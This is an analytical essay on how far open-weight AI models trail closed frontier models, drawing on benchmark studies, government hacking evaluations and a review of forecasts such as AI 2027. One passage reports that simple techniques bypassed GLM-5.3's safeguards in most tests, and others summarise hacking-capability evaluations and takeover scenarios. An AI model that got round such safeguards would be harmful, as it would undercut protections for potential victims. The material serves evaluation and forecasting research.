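Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. For each major open-weight release, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level closed models had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which closed models had reached about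 six months earlier. Organisations that cannot or will not run a Chinese model therefore face roughly twice the lag.

The longest estimates come from researchers who applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026. Eight were private, meaning that their owners do not publish the questions, and nine were public. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the researchers dropped any threshold where they judged that an untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in a few cases where they thought it too strict. About 110 lags remained. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

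All of these figures are for the strongest open-weight models, which hardly anyone can run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, and a consumer graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes at most. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year, and it had listed no update by late November 2026. That year is counted from when the first model reached the frontier score, so it already includes the months before any open-weight model caught up.

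### Hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability separately. Its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and concluded that they trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

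One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner, and 8 for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

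The other part used simulated computer networks. The one AISI described in detail requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The "7" in AISI's range is therefore GLM-5.2's lag, and V4-Pro trailed by more on this test. AISI gives the networks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer networks. The networks also lack active defenders.

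AISI also found large differences in cost, which a lag in months does not measure. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one attempt on the network with Opus, someone could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though none of them would get as far.

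The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, but places its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the GitHub user yaroslavvb applied the top-score method to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and got a shorter lag for the same model. The table collects these results for GLM-5.2.

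| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The longest of these lags is twice the shortest, although the open-weight model is the same in every row.

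In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The estimate doesn't show that the lag grew after July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

An open-weight model can also lag in hacking because its developer chose to limit that ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and reduced it before releasing the weights. Such a model can be three months behind the frontier in general and further behind in hacking.

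### Readings of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. It published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Sol and Fable were the strongest closed models available at the time. Two writers who follow the subject closely both rejected the conclusion that the lag had almost disappeared, which these results alone might suggest, but they disagreed about how large it still was.

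The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave the lower estimate in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. People had been debating whether the gap was six or nine months, and he thought it had shrunk to "say 3-5 months". He relied largely on outside rankings, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second on one general index, third on another and first in a contest for building web pages. He also thought distillation from American models had contributed relatively little, and that Moonshot had improved the model much as OpenAI and Anthropic improve theirs.

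In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He pointed out that Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at the maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. He expected Kimi K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than its scores suggested. An unofficial calculation on Epoch AI's index placed it between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Mowshowitz took this to mean the model was six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI, although Opus 4.6 was only a little over five months old.

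Mowshowitz also thought Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, partly because of distillation. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training is the later work that teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. He cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that Kimi K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, based on how well the model did mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

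Raschka's later figure of 95 days is at the bottom of Lambert's range. If Moonshot released the weights on the promised date, 95 days earlier was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores, and Mowshowitz's main argument was that those scores overstated the model's ability. The two writers agree that the lag could have been four or five months. They differ mostly over how far to discount good scores.

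### Why the estimates disagree

Public benchmarks probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Benchmark questions, or very similar ones, can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train for the kinds of task a well-known benchmark contains. This affects closed models too, but Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers concentrate on benchmarks slightly more because they want buyers to see them as close behind the best. He adds that it would be naive to attribute their success to this alone.

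GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by more on a private CAISI test than on a public one. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Opus 4.8. Leaked questions could explain why the gap was smaller on the public test, but so could the difficulty of the tests. CAISI's private test was much harder, and a test can hardly distinguish between models when they all score above 90%.

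Closed laboratories also hold back models, so the measured lag is shorter than the lag behind the best model in existence. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 but did not offer it to outside developers until April 2025, a delay of nearly four months, or about as long as the whole lag Epoch AI measured. Raschka and Epoch AI both mention the problem, but nobody outside the laboratories can correct for it because the delay varies and is usually secret. The correction matters for forecasts of what a laboratory can do with its own best system, but not for forecasts of what the public can buy.

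Poor hosting can make the lag look longer than it is. Anyone can offer an open-weight model as a service, and some hosts make small set-up errors that lower its scores. Private benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their owners often avoid the developer's own service to keep the questions secret, and instead use an outside host that promises not to store data. The researchers who compared 17 benchmarks warn that part of the lag on their private ones may come from such errors. CAISI avoided the problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights, running the model on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

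Testers also rarely adjust an open-weight model to the task, which again makes the lag look too long. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly. When CAISI left out a few lines of instructions that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. Moonshot, by contrast, ran Kimi K3 at its maximum effort setting, which makes the lag look too short if the closed models in the comparison ran with less effort.

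Safeguards can also distort the comparison in hacking and biology. A closed model that refuses a task scores zero on it, however capable it is, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Mowshowitz mentions a test of judgement in computational biology on which Kimi K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5, while Fable refused most of the questions. CAISI dealt with this by testing versions of the closed models with the outer filters switched off.

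Two smaller problems make the lag look too long. First, scores depend partly on luck, and the first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky. Benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early. Second, closed laboratories have had some exposure to supposedly private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its scores.

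These errors do not cancel out. The difference between private and public benchmarks is about four months, and the delay before a release can be just as long. By comparison, the measured effects of prompts are modest, and AISI calls its own underestimate slight. Bad hosting could explain some of the benchmark difference, but nobody has measured its total effect. Even so, the best open-weight models were probably further behind the best existing closed models than the usual estimate of three or four months.

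### Whether the lag is shrinking

The researchers who compared 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. They saw the same pattern on private and public benchmarks, although the two groups share no tests. By contrast, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, so whether the lag seems to be falling or rising may well depend on which release one measures from.

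V3's lag depends on the test. On the current version of the Intelligence Index, V3 is level with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older. Cloutier and colleagues compared models from V3's period on benchmarks from the same period and found V3 about level with GPT-4o, which was seven months older. On the index Epoch AI published in October 2025, the first closed models to outscore V3 came out only three and a half months before it. The current Intelligence Index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, so older models score very low, and yaroslavvb warns that the ranking of the weakest models is unreliable.

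AISI's comparison is the best evidence that the lag has shortened, because AISI tested the older and newer models on the same 70 tasks. But it covers only hacking, and only closed models up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Mowshowitz also doubts that the drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 months means much, because progress has sped up, so the shorter lag represents roughly as much progress as the longer one did.

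## What AI forecasts assumed about open models, and how they fared

Few forecasters state how many months open models will lag behind the frontier. Most imply a lag through what they leave out or when they assume other developers will catch up, so scoring their forecasts takes some interpretation. Several well-known forecasts also cover 2027 and later, and nobody can score those parts yet.

### Situational Awareness

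In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. He mentioned open models only in passing, but he made a prediction about them, which Dickson quotes in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*. Aschenbrenner granted that open models were "pretty good" at the time, but he expected "far more divergence" over the next couple of years between laboratories, between countries, and between open and proprietary models.

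His argument was about secrecy. In 2024 a number of companies had good models, whose quality depended mostly on how much money and how many chips each company had. But the leading laboratories were now making nearly all the progress in algorithms and had stopped publishing it. A company without those methods would presumably get less out of the same chips and fall further behind.

The couple of years in his forecast ended in mid-2026, and the gap between open and closed models had not widened. When he wrote, open-weight developers had just taken about 14 months to match GPT-4. Epoch AI later measured average lags of three and four months. On its index, the gap was about 7 points in 2025, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and 8 points in 2026.

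Aschenbrenner was right that the laboratories would keep their methods secret. OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1-preview, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek still matched the model 130 days later and published a description of its method.

The other two divergences didn't appear either. In May 2026, Dario Amodei guessed that rival laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the best American closed model in December.

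Some evidence supports Aschenbrenner. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had grown since early 2025, and the laboratories may have unreleased models that are further ahead. But even the 8-to-10-month lag that the comparison found on private benchmarks is shorter than the wait for an open equivalent of GPT-4.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research and races a Chinese rival. Dickson searched the text for open models and found none. The phrase "open source" appears once, in an aside about what some activists are discussing. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a shorter scenario published the same year, contains neither "open source" nor "open models".

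A forecast that doesn't mention open models can't be scored on them, but we can still check whether adding one would change its story. In AI 2027, for example, outside evaluators in July 2027 fine-tune a model that OpenBrain is about to release and find that it gives amateurs effective instructions for making a biological weapon. The danger stays manageable because the weights are on OpenBrain's servers and the model is very hard to talk out of its refusals. AI 2027 thus considers what would happen if terrorists obtained such weights, and its story depends on nobody publishing an equivalent model.

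Dickson ran the check on a later entry from one of the two endings, in which OpenBrain's model of February 2028 can plan the creation of mirror life. These organisms, built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, could destroy the biosphere. Dickson added the one-year lag that Epoch AI was then reporting and estimated that an open-weight model would have the same ability by February 2029, still within the period the story covers. With the four-month lag of 2026, the date would be June 2028, about when the public in the story first gets access to superintelligent AI. Both dates assume that open-weight developers would keep pace during an intelligence explosion, which Kokotajlo doubts.

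Kokotajlo's replies under the post explain why the scenario doesn't discuss open models. He said the authors had thought about them "a little bit" and had very limited space. He allowed for an open release in 2028 that would match OpenBrain's model of February 2027, which implies a lag of at least eleven months. In the more violent ending, he thought the leading company would realistically strike first at any rival or terrorist group that posed a real threat, but that probably none would pose one, so "it didn't seem worth talking about". He said the story has no engineered pandemic before 2028 because open-weight models would not yet be good enough to do the work on their own, and few groups would want to try.

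AI 2027 omits open models because its lead author, Kokotajlo, judged that they would not matter, but readers of the scenario had no way of knowing that. Dickson wanted such scenarios to explain why open models would disappear or stop mattering, not to make them the main storyline. Kokotajlo's comments give an explanation in a few sentences, though no event before 2027 can settle whether it is right.

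Dickson also made predictions, with mixed success. He described Meta as "extremely ideologically committed" to open releases, but by mid-2026 Meta was keeping its strongest models, such as Muse Spark 1.1, closed, according to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), an AI-written forecast. Dickson correctly expected OpenAI to publish an open model in the summer of 2025, though FutureSearch notes that OpenAI deliberately placed it far below the frontier. He also accepted the one-year lag but thought the gap was closing. He concluded that strong open models would keep appearing, and they have, though mostly from Chinese companies rather than Meta.

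### Alexander's "year or two"

The scenario gives no figure for the lag, but Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the leading companies' AIs in the story are "a year or two ahead" of the best open ones. He said this was not a bold prediction, because it was already true and the scenario only projected that the trend would continue.

In April 2025, a one-year lag was a reasonable estimate. It was Epoch AI's figure, the best published at the time, and Dickson used it to argue the opposite case. But it was probably already out of date. DeepSeek's R1 had matched o1-preview in January, and o1-preview was less than seven months old when AI 2027 came out. An average over 2023 and 2024 would have given a lot of weight to the long wait for an open model as good as GPT-4. Part of Alexander's error therefore came from the measurements available to him.

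A lag of two years had much less support, and the trend did not stay at one year either. Every 2026 estimate of the general lag is below twelve months, and the longest is 8 to 10 months, on private benchmarks. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind.

Alexander comes close to being right if the leading companies' AIs he wrote about include models they have not released. His wording allows this, and much of AI 2027 takes place inside a laboratory that holds its best models back. Adding a release delay as long as o3's, almost four months, to the longest estimate gives 12 to 14 months. This requires both the least favourable estimate for open models and a long delay, and Alexander has since lowered his estimate to about six months.

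The shorter lag affects Alexander's argument as well as his number. He expected the intelligence explosion to take a year or two, about as long as the lag he assumed. He reasoned that by the time the leading companies' AIs passed human level, open ones would be only somewhat better than the best AIs of April 2025, and so could not act as a check on superintelligence. If the explosion lasts twelve months and open-weight developers stay twelve months behind, the best open-weight model at the end will be as good as the best closed model was at the start. If they stay four months behind, it will be as good as the best closed model was eight months in. It might still be unable to compete with the laboratories' latest models, but it would be far better than the models of 2025.

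Open-weight models are already well past that level. In December 2026 the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about as well as a closed model released that September, 17 months after Alexander's post.

Alexander did better on a related prediction. He expected AI to frighten people with hacking before it frightened them with bioterrorism, partly because hackers outnumber would-be terrorists and need no laboratory supplies. Lichtenberg recounts that in spring 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an emergency meeting about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model capable of hacking. Alexander also thought developers might then hold back open models, and the record on that is mixed. Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that were easy to bypass. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer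 and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in tests.

### Forecasting questions with fixed answers

Scenario authors can say that a detail was not meant as a prediction. Forecasting sites avoid this by asking questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. On Metaculus, which combines volunteers' probability estimates, two such questions about open models have been at least partly decided.

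The Metaculus question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had a deadline of the start of 2027 and resolved yes. By Epoch AI's index, an open-weight model had matched GPT-4 by May 2024, more than two and a half years before the deadline. The final combined forecast of 63 people was 99%, but forecasters can update until a question closes, and by then the answer may be obvious. Their forecasts from 2023 would be more useful.

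Metaculus also scored the combined forecast over the whole life of the question, and it earned 22. On this scale, a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and complete certainty in the right answer earns 100. The forecasters may have been unsure for a long time, but a question that resolves long before its deadline also tends to produce a low score, so the score cannot show how well they did.

The other question is less clear. In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* for several years, and 126 people made forecasts. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

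The question resolved yes for 2025 even though open models had not caught up. The strongest open-weight model on 1 January 2025, DeepSeek V3, trailed closed models by months even on Epoch AI's index, the most favourable measure, and OpenAI's o1 was already out. Whoever resolved the question must have accepted a model somewhat behind the best as a "frontier" model. Someone who forecast no because they expected a lag of a few months could have been right about the lag and still lost points.

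The Manifold market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* tests Alexander's claim directly. It runs until 2030, and in April 2026 its price implied a 75% chance of yes. This is surprising because Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months the previous October. But only 16 people had traded, with a total of 765 units of Manifold's play money, so the price is weak evidence of informed opinion.

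The comments under the market suggest that it will be hard to resolve. One user argues that the premise has been false since mid-2023 and that the gap has never been more than eight months. Another reads "a year" loosely, to mean that open developers are not trading places with the leading laboratories, and points out that the laboratories use their models internally for months. Estimates of the gap also differ. The first user puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B eight months behind OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a much longer lag than Raschka or Epoch AI found for the same model.

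The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has asked its members to compare open and proprietary models on benchmarks. Published scores determine the answers to these questions, which avoids arguments about what "frontier" means.

FutureSearch takes a similar approach in its forecast for 2027. It gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be alone at the top of a major general leaderboard for at least 91 days, a quarter of the year. It gives a 35 to 45% chance that an open-weight model will reach first place at all, which would be unprecedented on such a broad ranking. These figures imply that an open-weight model that reaches the top has roughly a one-in-three chance of staying there long enough. The median lead on the frontier lasts only about seven weeks, so an open-weight leader would probably have to hold off several closed releases or regain first place after losing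 it. Nobody can check the forecast before 2028, and open models could miss the 91-day threshold even if they trailed closed ones by only two weeks.

### Parity on 3 December 2026

Forecasters have also expected open models to catch up sooner than they did. In mid-2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, looked at a chart circulating on Twitter that showed open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) explains that a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026, and its full title announced that a frontier open-source model would appear on that day.

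Dborin did not believe it and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports to show why. The average lag across them had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Coding was an exception and explained the chart, because open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

On the date Dborin's headline gave for parity, Raschka published measurements showing the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The straight line had therefore underestimated the gap by about three months, and the flat average had overestimated it by a little under two. The comparison is approximate because Raschka used a different index from the same firm, but no measure published that week showed parity.

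Better data would not have fixed the main problem with the straight line. Extended a little further, it would have shown open-weight models pulling ahead of closed ones at a steady rate, with no reason to think their developers could do this. Developers can close a gap by copying what others have shown to be possible, but only while someone is ahead of them. A forecaster who extrapolates a shrinking lag needs to explain why it is shrinking and whether that explanation would still apply once the lag reaches zero.

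### Amodei on hacking

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Amodei said Mythos had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, where an earlier model had found about 20, and tens of thousands overall, only a small fraction of which had been fixed. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind", which left roughly that long to fix the rest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* makes clear that he meant the time until Chinese models equalled Mythos.

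He was talking about Chinese models, not open ones, but the two groups overlapped because the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in the following months were open-weight.

Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* presented K3 alongside Amodei's estimate as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, because K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, whereas Amodei had been talking about hacking. The British and American testing institutes assessed K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

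K3 did far worse than its general scores would suggest. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. On a set of 41 tasks, the leading American models produced 20 full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target machine, and K3 produced none, according to The Decoder. However, the institutes found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was given a way in. K3 is therefore not evidence that Amodei's range was too long.

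GLM-5.3 is a better test. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3 as one. CAISI had published its assessment of the model on 17 September, a little over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. If GLM-5.3 counts as equal to Mythos, Amodei's lower limit of six months was slightly too long. If he was counting from the day he spoke, he was off by more, since only four and a half months had passed.

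Other evidence puts GLM-5.3 a little further back. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the model as approaching Mythos, not matching it. Barry puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, which is within Amodei's range of six to twelve months. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months, for older models, overlaps only with the bottom of that range. Altogether, six months was a good forecast and twelve was too long, so PYMNTS's headline, which left out the upper figure, was a better guide for readers than the full range.

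Amodei's guess about his American competitors was less accurate. He put them one to three months behind, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Lichtenberg notes that in British government tests, GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos at carrying out a complete attack. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally before the announcement, so the real gap may have been closer to Amodei's estimate.

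Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar forecast in April. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports his view that China would have open-source models with Mythos's capabilities within a year and a half. If GLM-5.3 qualifies, he was right, with about a year to spare. But his forecast would then have been a poor guide for planning, because a bank that had scheduled its repairs over eighteen months would have been less than a third of the way through when the model arrived.

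Anthropic has an interest in these forecasts. It sells access to closed models, and a warning that rivals with weak safeguards are catching up fast helps it justify its own cautious releases. Its staff also made the forecasts and ran one of the tests that support them. Epoch AI's figures are independent, so they are a better basis for judging Amodei's forecasts, which they also support.

### Warnings about an open-weight Mythos

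The arrival of GLM-5.3 was also a rare chance to check a forecast about consequences. Anthropic wrote when it announced Mythos that such capabilities would soon spread to people not committed to using them safely, and that the results for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

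Nathan Lambert collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A few weeks earlier he had argued that they were wrong, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

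Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He mostly stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website prepared by the attacker.

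He has good evidence against the claim that an open-weight model of this kind would cripple infrastructure within weeks, but weaker evidence about what an open release in April would have done. Defenders had Mythos, the better model, for more than five months before GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool before any of that work. The mild result in September might show that the danger was exaggerated, or that the lag gave defenders the time Amodei and AISI said it would.

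Lambert gave his first verdict after little more than a month, which was too soon to prove the warnings wrong, and the disclosures that made him nervous followed within weeks. The October incidents don't prove the warnings right either, because nobody has shown how many of them involved GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model.

### The kinds of error

AI 2027 and Clymer's scenario are the clearest examples of forecasts that leave out open models. AI 2027, at least, did so deliberately, based on a view about their consequences that readers could have checked more easily if it had been in the text.

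The best-supported criticism is that forecasts overestimated how long open models would lag. Aschenbrenner got the direction wrong, and Alexander's lowest figure was two to four times most later estimates. But not everyone close to the leading laboratories made this error. Amodei came close in 2026, when he had a specific capability in mind and better measurements existed. Dborin's headline implied too short a lag, although Dborin argued against it in the same post.

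The most serious criticism would be that forecasts misjudged the consequences of open release, but there is little evidence yet to test it. Kokotajlo's and Alexander's claims concern an intelligence explosion that has not happened. Events have begun to test only one forecast of consequences. It came from people who took open release very seriously, and early evidence suggests that some of them overstated the immediate harm.

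This is a small sample, and its members are not independent. Alexander and Kokotajlo worked on the same scenario, and Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both recently left OpenAI. Dickson selected the three scenarios because they were popular and criticised what they had in common, so they cannot show how often forecasters in general leave open models out. The Metaculus questions add two clear outcomes in favour of open models and one against, but do not show what the forecasters believed beforehand. Much of the verdict on Aschenbrenner and Alexander is also based on less than two years after R1, when a handful of Chinese companies kept publishing their best weights. If those companies had stopped in 2025, both men might now look right about the lag.

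## Why capabilities spread and when a lag still matters

If the Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights in 2025, capabilities would still have spread, but more slowly, because everyone outside the leading laboratories would have had to wait until they could afford to train a comparable model themselves. Open release removes most of that wait. The main defence of forecasts that focus on the leading laboratories is that even the short remaining delay could make open models arrive too late to matter.

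### Cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the spread of capabilities with a simple model. A developer spends a sum *i* on compute, the computing power used for training. Hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those calculations produce. Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ represents the hardware and *f*ₐ the algorithms, both of which improve over time.

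These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvements also let developers get a better model for the same money, which helps the richest developers as much as anyone (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a leading laboratory, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X, but as efficiency improves, the laboratory becomes able to, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the laboratory and the company have both moved well beyond X. Critics of laboratory-centred forecasts mostly focus on the access effect and defenders on the performance effect. Both effects happen at once, so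 a capability can become common while its first developer stays as far ahead as ever.

A lead in capabilities matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model is worth almost nothing and latecomers catch up. A lead matters more where people compete for a fixed prize, as in automated trading, where a firm that is very slightly faster can take most of the profit.

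### The wait without open release

The diagrams in the paper make no claim about how fast costs fall, but if the rate is constant, the wait is easy to calculate. Suppose a capability costs *C* to train today, a group can spend *B*, and the cost falls *r*-fold a year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*ᵗ, and the group can afford it when

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*).

A group with $1 million could afford a capability that now costs $100 million in about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, or in 2 years if they fall tenfold a year. These inputs are illustrative, but press reports put the training cost of GPT-4 at up to $100 million, and the ImageNet figures imply a fall of nearly fourfold a year.

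Epoch AI's newest efficiency estimate implies a faster fall in cost. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Chips also get cheaper, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain at 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together, these cut the cost about fifteenfold a year, which gives a wait of 1.7 years. The lower and upper ends of Ho's interval give waits of 4.2 and 1.1 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a rate above Ho's interval, but that would shorten the wait only to about a year.

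Ho has little confidence in any of these numbers. The error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and he accepts that a critic may be right that one of his earlier growth rates was up to nine times too high.

A small group may also wait longer than the formula suggests, because some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In experiments Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past efficiency gains would have looked much smaller if compute had not grown. Someone with $1 million would therefore get only part of the efficiency gain that a laboratory gets.

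The cost of training frontier models is also rising, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. A group with a fixed budget of $1 million therefore waits longer to match each year's best model than it did for the previous year's. The extra wait is about 14 months if the cost of matching a given model falls threefold a year, and between five and six months if it falls fifteenfold.

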